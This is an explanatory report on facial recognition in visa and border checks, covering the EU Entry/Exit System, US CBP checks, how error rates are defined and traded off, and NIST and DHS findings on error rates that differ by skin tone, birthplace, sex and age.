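# Facial recognition in visa and border processing: error rates, unequal errors, privacy and regulation

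## How a face check works, from visa application to border gate

Facial recognition software compares photographs of travellers' faces. Governments use it in visa and border processing to confirm that the person at a border is the rightful holder of a passport, and to check whether someone who claims to be new is already in their records. Border officers have long done the first check by eye. Now a camera at the border takes a new picture, and an algorithm compares it with a reference photograph stored on the passport chip or in a database.

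Face checks at borders have become routine. In April 2026 eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large border databases, announced in *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026) that all 29 countries of the Schengen area, which have a common external border, had deployed the Entry/Exit System (EES). This database records the faces, fingerprints and border crossings of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. A US rule in force since 26 December 2025 extends face checks to all foreigners entering or leaving the country. How often these checks fail, and whom the failures harm, depends on a few technical choices that come up during a single journey.

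### The photograph, the template and the score

Ama, an invented traveller, lives in Accra, has never been to Europe and wants to attend a trade fair in Frankfurt. As a Ghanaian, she needs a visa. The visa office collects her photograph and fingerprints and stores them in the Visa Information System (VIS), the EU's database of visa applications.

The photo taken at the visa application office is probably the best one taken of a traveler on the whole trip. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition algorithms, uses both application-office and border-crossing pictures and describes them in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The application-office pictures come from a dedicated camera with an attendant present, and show a uniform pose, good exposure and no glasses. The border-crossing pictures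 are of medium quality, with flaws in head pose, cropping and exposure.

Facial recognition software processes a picture in three steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). It first detects whether the picture contains a face. It then extracts features from the face and turns them into a list of numbers called a template. Finally, it compares this template with another and produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two are.

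Developers choose their own scales for the score. According to NIST, some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. A border agency that changes supplier, or often just installs a new version of the same algorithm, therefore has to set its cut-off again. The score is not a probability, so 64 on a scale of 100 does not mean a 64% chance that the pictures show the same person.

### Two different questions

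The visa office wants to know whether Ama has applied before under another name. Her own account of who she is cannot settle that, so the software has to compare her face with many stored faces. This is called identification, or one-to-many search, and the set of stored faces is called the gallery. A watchlist search works the same way, with a gallery of people the authorities want to stop or question. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017), which created the EES, requires visa officers to consult that database. They may search it by passport details, by fingerprints, or by fingerprints combined with a face image, but the regulation does not list a search by face alone.

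The check at Frankfurt is narrower. It tests only whether Ama is the person identified in the passport she hands over. A kiosk reads the photograph from the passport's chip, a camera photographs her, and the software computes one score comparing the two pictures. This is called verification, or one-to-one comparison. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the system declares a match and Ama passes the face check. Otherwise, an officer looks at her and the passport and decides.

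A face match alone does not admit a traveller, who must also have a valid visa and days left in their permitted stay. Under the EU's rules on kiosks and automatic gates, reproduced by EU Monitor, the guard supervising the crossing may also refer a person for other reasons.

One-to-many search is the harder task. NIST points out that when a person is not in the gallery, the algorithm must give a low score to every entry. One high score among thousands is enough to cause a false match.

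### The four error rates

Each kind of check can go wrong in two directions, which gives four rates.

| Rate | Check | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | One-to-one | Share of comparisons of two different people that the system wrongly declares a match |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | One-to-one | Share of comparisons of one person's own photographs that the system wrongly declares a non-match |
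| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | One-to-many | Share of searches by people absent from the gallery that still return someone |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | One-to-many | Share of searches by people present in the gallery that fail to return them |

To measure the one-to-one error rates, a tester runs the algorithm on pairs of photographs and divides the number of scores on the wrong side of the threshold by the number of pairs. For the false match rate, NIST pairs different people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. This matters because someone borrowing a passport will pick one whose photograph looks like them, so a test on random strangers would make the algorithm look safer than it is.

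The European Union and NIST define the false positive identification rate (FPIR) differently. The EU regulation defines it as the proportion of returned matches that do not belong to the traveller, while NIST uses the proportion of searches that return a wrong match. Suppose officers run 10,000 searches on people who are not in the gallery, and ten of them return a stranger. By NIST's definition, the FPIR is 0.1%. If the system also returned 90 correct matches in that period, ten of its 100 matches were wrong, and the FPIR under the regulation, read literally, is 10%. European and American figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

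Some checks fail before any comparison, because the camera may not find the face or the picture may be too dark or blurred to yield a template. *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* (Tamir Israel, 2020), a study of border systems, lists this as the failure to acquire rate and counts it within the two false negative rates. The minimum picture quality is a policy choice, so an agency can reject more pictures at the camera to get more accurate comparisons afterwards. A failed capture and a failed comparison look the same to the traveller, because the gate stays shut in both cases.

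### What moving the threshold does

A set of invented scores shows the trade-off. Ten travellers present their own passports and score 52, 61, 68, 74, 79, 83, 86, 90, 93 and 96. Ten impostors present somebody else's and score 8, 12, 17, 21, 26, 33, 38, 47, 56 and 64.

| Threshold | Genuine travellers rejected (FNMR) | Impostors accepted (FMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
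| 70 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

No threshold classifies everyone correctly, because the highest-scoring impostor (64) scores above the lowest-scoring genuine traveller (52). A better algorithm or camera can separate the two sets of scores, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Real error rates are far lower than in this example, so low that NIST plots false positives on a logarithmic scale, but the same trade-off applies.

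The impostors' scores also show why one-to-many search needs a stricter threshold. Suppose they came from a single search that compared one newcomer with ten strangers in a gallery. At a threshold of 60, nine of the ten comparisons are correct, but one stranger scores 64, so the search still returns a wrong person.

Agencies usually set the threshold according to the false positive rate they will accept. Some base that rate on a security target, and others, as NIST notes, on the number of candidates their human reviewers can handle.

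### Why "demographic differential" is the better term

A border system normally applies one threshold to everybody, because it cannot reset the threshold for each face. If scores run higher for some groups than for others, the groups will have different error rates. Suppose a second group's scores are all ten points higher than those in the invented figures, for genuine travellers and impostors alike. At a threshold of 60, the first group has an FNMR of 10% and an FMR of 10%. The second has an FNMR of 0% and an FMR of 20%, the same rates the first group would have at a threshold of 50.

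The second group's honest travellers get through the gate more easily, but its passports are also easier for an impostor to use. The word "bias" doesn't describe both effects, and NIST also avoids it because it already has different meanings in statistics, sociology, electrical engineering and AI. A demographic differential is a difference in a stated error rate between stated groups, such as groups defined by birthplace, sex, age or skin tone. Anyone using the term has to name the error rate. The term leaves open whether the difference does harm, because that depends on where in the process the error occurs. NIST's tests have found such differences, some of them very large.

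### Who bears each error

At the gate, a false non-match delays the genuine traveller, who may miss a connection and then has an interview with an officer who has just seen a machine reject her. A false match lets an impostor through, which harms the state and sometimes the person whose passport it was.

Errors have different consequences at the visa office. NIST gives the example of a person who was refused a visa and applies again under another name. If the search misses the old record, the applicant benefits and the country bears the risk. A false positive links an honest applicant to a stranger's record. If Ama's fingerprints or face had matched the record of someone else's refusal, she would have had to explain a history that was not hers, possibly without knowing about the match.

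False matches have a third set of consequences when passengers board an aircraft by facial recognition. A stowaway who matches any entry in the gallery flies without paying, and a passenger at the wrong gate who matches somebody on that flight may end up in the wrong country. The airline can face a penalty for bringing in someone the destination won't admit.

If one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 2%, then out of a million travellers the gates reject almost 20,000 genuine ones and at most 100 impostors. More than 99% of the people whom officers see after a failed match are who they claim to be, so an officer who treats each failure as a sign of fraud will nearly always be wrong.

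### Where the checks run in late 2026

The data in the EES depends on whether the visitor needs a visa. For visa-exempt visitors, such as British and American citizens, the border guard records passport details, a face image and four fingerprints, normally from the right hand. For Ama, the guard records passport details and a face image, because her fingerprints are already in the VIS. Children under 12 give no fingerprints.

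The European Union's regulation requires a live picture of the face. If lighting or equipment makes a good one impossible, guards may copy the photograph from the passport chip instead, but only after software confirms that it matches the traveller. Each country must report every year how many travellers this affected. Ama's visa photograph has no role in this face check. The regulation gives the Commission two years from the start of the EES to report on whether VIS photographs are good enough for automated matching.

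On a first crossing, the guard searches the EES by name and passport details and finds nothing. The regulation then lets the guard run a one-to-many search, using fingerprints alone or fingerprints and the face, to see whether the database holds the same person under another identity. The guard also checks a visa holder's fingerprints one-to-one against the VIS. If there is no reason to refuse entry, the guard opens a file and records the date, time and place of entry. In the staffed version, which the EU infographic *Entry/Exit System (EES) Border Check Process* (2025) illustrates, the guard also asks the traveller questions.

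A repeat crossing is shorter. On every entry and exit, the guard or gate uses the passport details to find the traveller's file, then compares the live face with the stored one or checks fingerprints instead. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, expects the face to be the usual choice. If one check fails, the guard or gate tries the other, which protects against false non-matches, though visa-exempt children under 12 have no fingerprints on file. Where the kiosk and automatic gate are separate, the gate verifies identity again so that one person cannot register at the kiosk and another walk through.

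According to the Council of the EU's *How the entry/exit system works*, the EES now operates at all external crossing points and passport stamping has ended. But the British consumer organisation Which?, in the autumn 2026 version of its *Entry/Exit System update*, found no biometric capture for car passengers at Dover, and found that Eurostar was enrolling only some premium passengers and members of its loyalty club. Over the summer, countries could suspend face and fingerprint capture when queues grew too long. Hughes (2026), in *Travelling to Europe?*, reported that this power would lapse on 6 September. Nine days after that date, Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026) listed nine states with reported informal approval to go on using it, including France, Italy and Germany, so Ama could land at Frankfurt on a busy morning and not be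 photographed.

At US airports, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses its Traveler Verification Service (TVS) to compare a live photograph with a gallery of the travellers it expects there that day, according to the Congressional Research Service. This identifies travellers by their faces, whereas checks in Europe identify them by their passports, so the US check carries the risks of a one-to-many search. CBP also makes one-to-one comparisons with travel documents. The new rule covers airports, seaports and land crossings, and US citizens may decline the face check.

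Elsewhere, the familiar face checks are at passport gates and kiosks. Canada had face recognition kiosks in its arrival halls by 2020. According to Which?, British passport holders can already use automatic gates at airports in Germany and Bulgaria, and at Lisbon, Faro, Prague and Rome Fiumicino.

### What governments want from it

The main objectives of the EES regulation are to calculate how long each visitor has stayed, find overstayers, automate checks, and combat identity fraud and the misuse of travel documents. Police forces may consult the database in cases of terrorism and serious crime. The Council of the EU also lists shorter waiting times as an aim, but the airline association IATA estimates that a check takes about 90 seconds under the EES, up from 20 to 25 seconds before.

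The case on fraud and overstays is reasonable. An ink stamp belongs to a passport, so a person with two passports can have two histories. A file tied to a face and fingerprints follows the person. The gains in speed are more doubtful. Tamir Israel accepts that automation brings real gains at borders but argues that agencies overstate them. In his example, a system able to verify the documents of 98% of travellers may clear only 85% in practice, because gates often exclude the young and the old and the law requires an officer in some cases. He calls the share of travellers sent to manual processing for any reason the operational rejection rate, which is a better guide to an airport's queues than any FNMR.

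These aims also conflict over where to set the threshold. An agency worried about borrowed passports will want a high threshold, which sends more genuine travellers to the desk, while an airport worried about queues will want a low one. Each can cite an objective in the same regulation to support its choice.

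## Why genuine travellers are rejected, and who is rejected most

At the Frankfurt kiosk, Ama can fail at three steps even though the passport is hers. The software may find no face in the camera's picture, or a quality check may reject the picture, and testers count both as failures to acquire. If the picture passes, the match score may still fall below the threshold, which is called a false non-match.

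A genuine traveller's chance of rejection depends on both failures to capture a usable image and false non-matches. Suppose a kiosk fails to capture a usable image of 7% of travellers and its algorithm has a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%. The kiosk accepts 93% × 99% of genuine travellers, about 92%, and rejects the other 8%, but an agency that published only the FNMR would report 1%.

Tests can also hide capture failures when testers calculate error rates only from the faces the software found, because this leaves out many of the hardest pictures. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one face detector missed 14.9% of the images, and adding a second cut that to 3.4%. Another system missed 22% on its default setting, mostly small faces in CCTV stills and video, but only 3.3% after the researchers changed that setting.

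### Light and exposure

Border cameras often face a bright background, which leaves the traveller's face too dark. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* web page, which gives its current results by demographic group, describes two faults: weak lighting or underexposure of dark-skinned people, and overexposure of fair-skinned people.

Photographs of faces lose detail when they are too dark or too bright. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) measures how much information a picture of a face holds by how much brightness varies across the skin. This variation is greatest at medium brightness and shrinks as the face gets darker or brighter. In the photographs, African Americans' faces were darker on average than Caucasians', though the two groups overlapped widely. A camera with one exposure setting will therefore lose detail in more dark-skinned faces than light-skinned ones.

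The reference photograph also matters. According to *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), the FNMR rises when the two photographs differ greatly in exposure, or when both are underexposed or overexposed. Border checks are prone to large differences in exposure because they compare a carefully lit portrait with a picture taken in an arrivals hall.

### Camera height, glasses and masks

A camera at a fixed height captures a very tall or very short traveller's face at an angle, as if the person were nodding. NIST notes that this angle, called pitch, affects most algorithms, and that many cameras do not adjust to each person's height. Police mugshot cameras are placed about two metres away, which keeps the angle small.

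In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the scientists who run NIST's tests, said users should expect the technology to work when the head is turned no more than about 5 degrees up, down or to either side, and tilted no more than 8 degrees towards a shoulder. The best algorithms now cope with far larger angles. Grother used ten of them to search for his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people, and a photograph in full profile still brought the portrait to the top of the list with a high score. The test used one man's face and recent software, so it is weak evidence about a gate that an airport bought years ago.

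Glasses and masks hide part of the face. During the pandemic, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, tested 60 systems on volunteers with and without masks. According to Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races*, the best systems matched every unmasked volunteer in all racial groups, but none reached a 95% match rate for Black volunteers in masks. The errors arose both in capturing images and in comparing them.

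### Ageing since the photograph

A passport photograph may be nearly ten years old when a gate uses it, and similarity scores fall as a face changes. This affects newer algorithms much less. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. One from 2014 gave a score that 48% of pairs of different people would reach, and another from that year also failed to match the photographs. The algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. A border agency that keeps old software will reject people a current version would recognise.

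Teenagers' faces change fastest. Grother reported a one-to-many test with 3.8 million searches against a gallery of 1.6 million airport entry photographs. Among people enrolled as young teenagers and searched for ten years later, an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. It made the fewest errors on people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. These are not rejection rates for passport gates, which make an easier one-to-one comparison, and Grother notes that some algorithms did much better. His short list of remaining causes of error includes long-term ageing, childhood, injury and very poor picture quality.

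### Results by region of birth

NIST measures false non-matches by simulating a border gate. It compares a medium-quality photograph from an airport immigration desk with a high-quality portrait of the same person, and groups the results by region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that one in 100,000 comparisons of different people produces a match.

For NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to its first large study of group differences, each algorithm made 1,442,511 such comparisons of people born in 24 countries. Sample sizes varied widely, with 292,857 comparisons for Mexico, 12,884 for Ghana and 2,027 for Somalia, so the estimates for the smaller groups are less certain.

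*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. It found that false negative rates often differed between groups by a factor below 3, while false positive rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. With border photographs, false negative rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, and the effect was stronger among older people. Differences between algorithms were larger still. In NIST's plots, the rates of one algorithm fit on a scale that ended at about 3%, while another required a scale up to 100%.

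Which groups had the highest false negative rates depended on the photographs. With US police mugshots, the rates were higher for Asian and American Indian people and lowest for white and African American people. Grother and colleagues attributed this change to image quality, because police had taken the mugshots with a standard set-up designed to photograph people of all races well, and the border pictures fell short of such standards. If dark skin itself caused the errors, African Americans should have had high rates with the mugshots too. The comparison is imperfect because the mugshot records list race, while the border records list only country of birth.

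NIST last updated its current table on 5 March 2025. Each row gives one algorithm's lowest and highest FNMR for any region of birth, the ratio between them, and several measures of spread, so there is no single current figure for how much more often face recognition rejects Africans than Europeans. According to Biometric Update's *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors, including cultural norms*, the most accurate algorithms show very small differences between demographic groups in NIST's latest testing.

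Two hypothetical algorithms show how the ratios in such a table can mislead a buyer. The geometric mean in the last column is the fourth root of the product of the four rates.

| Algorithm | FNMR in four regions | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.9% | 4.5 | 2.35 |
| Y | 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% | 1.6 | 1.25 |

Y's rejection rates are more equal across regions, but Y rejects more people than X in every region. Travellers from the region where X performs worst are rejected 9 times in 1,000, while those from the region where Y performs best are rejected 50 times in 1,000. Comparing algorithms for fairness therefore requires the rejection rates as well as the ratio between them.

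NIST's border data are also limited because country of birth is a rough stand-in for ethnicity and NIST has no measurements of the travellers' skin. It therefore cannot separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of height, glasses or the particular camera.

### Two kiosks in Maryland

DHS pays for experiments at the Maryland Test Facility, where volunteers use complete facial recognition systems in a simulated airport or border crossing. Staff record each volunteer's age, height and race, and measure how light their skin is by pressing a colour meter to both temples.

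*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) tested two kiosks intended for travel processing, both already in limited use. Each of 624 volunteers used System A and then System B. System A failed to acquire two people (0.32%), and System B failed to acquire 44 (7.05%). System A was able to photograph 43 of the 44 people System B missed.

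System B failed for 17.74% of the volunteers in the darkest-skinned band and for none in one of the much lighter bands. It failed for 15.38% of people with glasses and 3.26% of those without, and for 24.05% of people with a head covering and 4.59% of those without. These factors overlap; older people, for example, are more likely to wear glasses. Cook and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of failure while the others stay constant. They began with race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, head covering and glasses, and kept only the factors that improved the model enough to justify the added complexity.

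The model of failure rates kept skin lightness, head covering, glasses and age as predictors. Race was excluded because measured skin lightness predicted the failures better. For a person of average age with no glasses or head covering, the estimated failure rate is 8.03% for the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% for the lightest.

The researchers suspected the face finder in System B, which used an older method from OpenCV, a free software library downloaded more than half a million times a day. They ran that method and two other free face finders on the pictures from System A and on portraits from a controlled enrolment session with a grey background and no glasses.

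| Face finder | Missed in enrolment portraits | Missed in System A's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, older method | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib, older method | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The Congressional Research Service reports the best-known numbers from this study, saying that some systems detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned subjects and about 76% of darker-skinned ones. These are the paper's model estimates for the lightest and darkest skin in the sample, using OpenCV's older face finder on System A's pictures, not detection rates observed in a kiosk. The estimated failure rate for the darkest skin, 24.34%, has a standard error of eight percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain even though its direction is clear.

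Neither System A's own software nor the neural network showed an apparent gap between groups. All three face finders worked almost perfectly for everyone on the enrolment portraits. Height was the main factor in Dlib's failures on the kiosk pictures, with an estimated failure rate of 0.02% for the shortest volunteers and 22.8% for the tallest.

Cook and colleagues give two reasons why earlier testing could have missed System B's fault. A laboratory test with well-posed pictures would have shown an error rate below 1%. A trial in which most users had light skin could have produced a good average that hid the system's failures on other users.

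### Scores across 158 systems

Besides the kiosk study, which was about finding faces, DHS has tested how skin tone and other traits affect the comparison, in trials at the same facility that pair commercial cameras with commercial matching algorithms. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) analysed 148 such pairs from the 2019 and 2020 trials, which had 422 and 560 volunteers. For each pair, they fitted a linear model of the similarity scores between volunteers and their own earlier photographs. Skin lightness stayed in 61% of the models and race in only 6%, and every model that included race also included skin lightness.

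Men scored higher than women in 46% of the models. When the researchers used reference photographs taken the same day, the share of models with a sex effect fell by more than half. They conclude that the effect seems to come from changes in appearance over time. If so, a better camera at the gate would do little to reduce it.

A 2023 DHS report extended this work to 158 combinations, tested between 2019 and 2021. According to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain*, the sample was 1,590 volunteers, 949 of them unique individuals, in a simulated unattended border checkpoint. Accounts of the skin-tone result conflict. The Congressional Research Service writes that 99% of models gave higher scores to lighter-skinned participants, while Biometric Update reports that 57% gave lower scores for darker skin. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition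 system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) found skin-tone effects in 85 of 158 combinations, or 54%.

The most likely explanation is that the 99% refers only to the models in which skin lightness had an effect. If so, slightly more than half of the combinations showed an effect, and lighter-skinned people scored higher in nearly all of those. The figures for women agree better, with women scoring lower in about three-quarters of models. Glasses lowered scores in 96% of models.

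A lower score leads to a rejection only if it drops below the threshold, and a good system scores genuine travellers well above it. In trial results presented by Vemury and Sirotin, the top systems identified more than 98% of people in every group. The median system missed the trial's target for volunteers with darker skin, and the worst had a 10% gap between skin tones. The 2022 trial put 575 volunteers through four camera systems in groups of two or four, and ten matching algorithms processed the pictures, according to MeriTalk's *DHS report facial rec results promising despite tech issues*. Nine of the 40 combinations reached 95% for all skin tones, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023). A traveller's risk of rejection therefore depended heavily on which product the agency had bought.

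### What better cameras can fix

Much of the gap in capture can be fixed. Sirotin and Vemury suggest adjusting the lighting, moving the camera to suit the person's height and asking people to take off their glasses. Replacing an old face detector may do more than any of these. The neural network that Cook and colleagues tested also runs in OpenCV.

A less obvious problem is that cameras can record skin colour inaccurately. Vemury and Sirotin measured the facial skin of more than 1,000 volunteers on a standard lightness scale, and the values ranged from 23 to 66. Engineers calibrate cameras by photographing charts of coloured squares, but the charts Vemury and Sirotin examined did not cover that range evenly, and some squares were lighter than any human face. Commercial systems also produced pictures that had the wrong skin colour or were over- or underexposed.

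Stricter quality checks are a more doubtful remedy. A kiosk that discards poor pictures will have a lower FNMR, but if it takes poor pictures of dark-skinned people more often, their failures will happen at the capture instead of the comparison, and just as many of them will be sent to an officer. Sirotin and Vemury list how quality measures relate to demographic groups as an open question. The measures may also be of little help. OFIQ, a free tool that eu-LISA maintains for rating face pictures, was of very limited value for DHS's own uses, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*.

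Grother and colleagues point out that travellers can usually remedy a false negative by trying again. This works best when the cause is random, such as a blink or a turned head. If each attempt independently fails 8% of the time, only 0.64% of travellers fail twice. But a camera that underexposes a dark face will probably do so again, so a second attempt helps little. An agency can tell which kind of failure it has by counting how many people in each group fail twice.

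Improving the camera does not fix every cause of false rejection. According to Biometric Update, researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute, reviewed the literature and found no consensus that skin tone is the main cause of unequal accuracy. Hairstyles, beards and make-up also hide or alter parts of the face, and their use varies with sex and culture. Better lighting does not correct the mismatch when a traveller has shaved off the beard shown in their photograph. Officers can ask people to remove head coverings only in some situations.

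Ageing is the hardest cause of false rejections to fix through engineering, because the problem is an outdated reference photograph. A newer photograph would solve it, but the one on a passport chip stays the same until the holder renews the passport. The fingerprint fallback in the EES reduces the problem, though not for visa-exempt children under 12, whose faces are changing quickly.

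## False matches between strangers, by birthplace, sex and age

If a stranger passed the face check at Frankfurt with Ama's passport, that would be a false match. False matches can happen even when both photos are excellent, whereas false rejections often result from a poor photo. NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between the faces. How often they happen depends heavily on the two people's birthplaces, sex and age.

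### Why one threshold gives many false match rates

If photos of different people in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than in another, that group has a higher false match rate (FMR) at the same threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier research that linked unequal error rates to such differences in scores.

A small shift in scores can produce a large difference in errors, because the threshold lies far into the upper tail of strangers' scores. Suppose strangers' scores in group A follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above their average.

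| Strangers' average score | FMR | Compared with group A |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 in 32,000 | 1 time |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 1 in 4,300 | 7 times |
| One standard deviation higher | 1 in 740 | 43 times |

Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. A given shift in scores increases the rate of a rare error by a larger factor than that of a common one, which may be one reason why false match rates differ between groups so much more than false non-match rates do. If 1% of genuine travellers score below the threshold, lowering their scores by half a standard deviation raises the share to 3.4%, a factor of 3.4 instead of 7.

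Many academic studies don't show how false positive rates differ between groups, according to Grother and colleagues, because they compare groups' false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate. That amounts to giving each group its own threshold, which working systems rarely do.

### How NIST measures the differences

NIST tests one-to-one algorithms on pairs of high-quality frontal portraits, matched for sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, or one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. It then uses that threshold to calculate the FMR for each of 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions, five age bands and two sexes. The test uses more than a billion pairs, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 policy report from the Federation of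 American Scientists.

NIST compares South Asia with Eastern Europe by dividing the South Asian false match rate by the Eastern European one for each of the ten combinations of age and sex, then taking the geometric mean of the ten ratios. This keeps a region from looking worse merely because its sample contains many elderly people.

### From the 2019 study to the current table

The 2019 study by Grother and colleagues, NIST report 8280, covered 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. In the immigration application photographs, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and rates often differed between countries by a factor of 100. In the mugshots, rates were highest for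 American Indians and elevated for African American and Asian people. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and collections, though this gap was smaller than the one between races. Children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

The algorithms in that study are now at least seven years old, but the gaps persist in newer ones. The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's table of March 2025. The most accurate algorithm in it falsely matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were roughly 1 in 50 and 1 in 15,000. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the average FMR was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. (NIST's own description of the table's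 columns names East Africa, not West Africa.)

The figure of 358 needs more caution than the averages. It is the ratio of two extremes among 50 groups, some of them small, and dividing one uncertain estimate by another makes the result more uncertain. Wrong labels can also inflate a rate. If a database holds one person under two names, an algorithm that correctly recognises the face is recorded as making a false match, and these labelling errors may be more common in some countries' records than in others.

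Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his firm sees error rates differ by a factor of only about 1.5 between racial groups. This is a private remark from a vendor, without published data to support it. It could still be true of his firm's product, because the gaps vary greatly between algorithms.

### One algorithm, group by group

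In slides from December 2025, NIST examines an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. NIST applies the same threshold, 30.70 on the developer's own scale, to every comparison.

| Pairs of strangers | FMR | False matches in 33,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 | 2 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 | 165 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 | 458 |

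A buyer who read only the overall target would expect one false match in 33,000 for everyone. Another chart in the same slides gives a rate of 1 in 24,000 for the Polish men, but that uncertainty matters little compared with a gap of more than 200 times.

Suppose a smuggler holds 50 stolen passports of Nigerian women over 65 and has a client of the same description. At these rates, if the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one passport photograph matches her is about 50%. For a Polish male client aged 20 to 35 and 50 passports of similar men, it is about 0.3%. A smuggler who picks the passport that looks most like the client will have a better chance of a match than these figures suggest.

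The slides also compare men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries with one another. The Innovatrics algorithm falsely matches two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550 comparisons. The rate is about once in 2,400 for a Ghanaian and a Nigerian, once in 4,600 for a Ghanaian and a Haitian, and once in 8,500 for a Ghanaian and a Kenyan. For a Ghanaian and a Pole it is one in a million, the lowest value on the chart. Someone trying to travel on another person's Ghanaian passport therefore has the best chance of passing if they come from Ghana or nearby.

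### Two ways to sum up the spread

Fifty rates per algorithm are too many for a buyer to compare, so NIST condenses them into summary measures. The standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, requires two of these measures. In the formulas below, r₁ to rₙ are the false match rates of n groups.

The worst-case ratio divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates:

max(r₁, …, rₙ) ÷ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

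A result of 1 means that all groups have the same rate.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, adds up the differences between all pairs of groups and scales the sum by the average rate, r̄:

Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| ÷ (2 × n² × r̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all the rates are equal and approaches 1 when one group has nearly all the errors. With few groups it cannot reach 1, so some versions multiply it by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of groups.

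In an invented example, four groups have rates of 1, 2, 4 and 32 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The product of these rates is 256, whose fourth root is 4, so the worst-case ratio is 32 ÷ 4 = 8. For the Gini coefficient, the differences between the six pairs of groups are 1, 3, 31, 2, 30 and 28, which add up to 95. The formula counts each pair twice, giving 190. The average rate is 9.75 and the number of groups squared is 16, so the coefficient is 190 ÷ (2 × 16 × 9.75) = 0.61, or 0.81 when adjusted for the small number of groups.

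If the developer improves the algorithm only for the best-served group, from 1 false match per 100,000 to 0.01 per 100,000, the worst-case ratio rises from 8 to 25 even though no group is worse off. The Gini coefficient rises only from 0.61 to 0.64. If a group's rate is exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero and the ratio is undefined. NIST discussed this problem with very low rates in its 2022 draft on summary measures, report 8429, but still treated the worst-case ratio as the leading candidate, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

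Like the ratios for false rejections, both measures also do not show the overall level of error, so a buyer needs the worst group's actual FMR as well.

### How widely algorithms differ

In the 2022 test results, the worst-case ratio for false matches ranged from slightly over 6 for one algorithm to over 300 for another. Almost all the ratios for false non-matches were between 1 and 2.

Companies' claims of fairness often rest on a favourable choice of comparison. Corsight AI announced in 2022 that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across Black and white test groups. In the same round of results, its worst-case ratio for false matches was 20.63, meaning that the group with the highest rate, out of the full set, had about 20 times the geometric mean. Idemia, whose software also ranks among the most accurate, claimed near-identical rates between demographic groups,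 according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. The Federation's analysis gives Idemia some support, as it found that gaps by region, sex and age had all narrowed over successive versions of the company's software.

The groups with the highest false match rates also differ between algorithms. In his 2026 talk, Grother showed NIST's chart for an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. The table below compares that algorithm with the Innovatrics one for pairs of strangers from the same country. Both sets of rates come from the same collection of application photographs and the same overall target of 0.00003.

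| Group | Innovatrics, 2023 | CloudWalk, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men, 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Chinese men, 20 to 35 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 76,000 |
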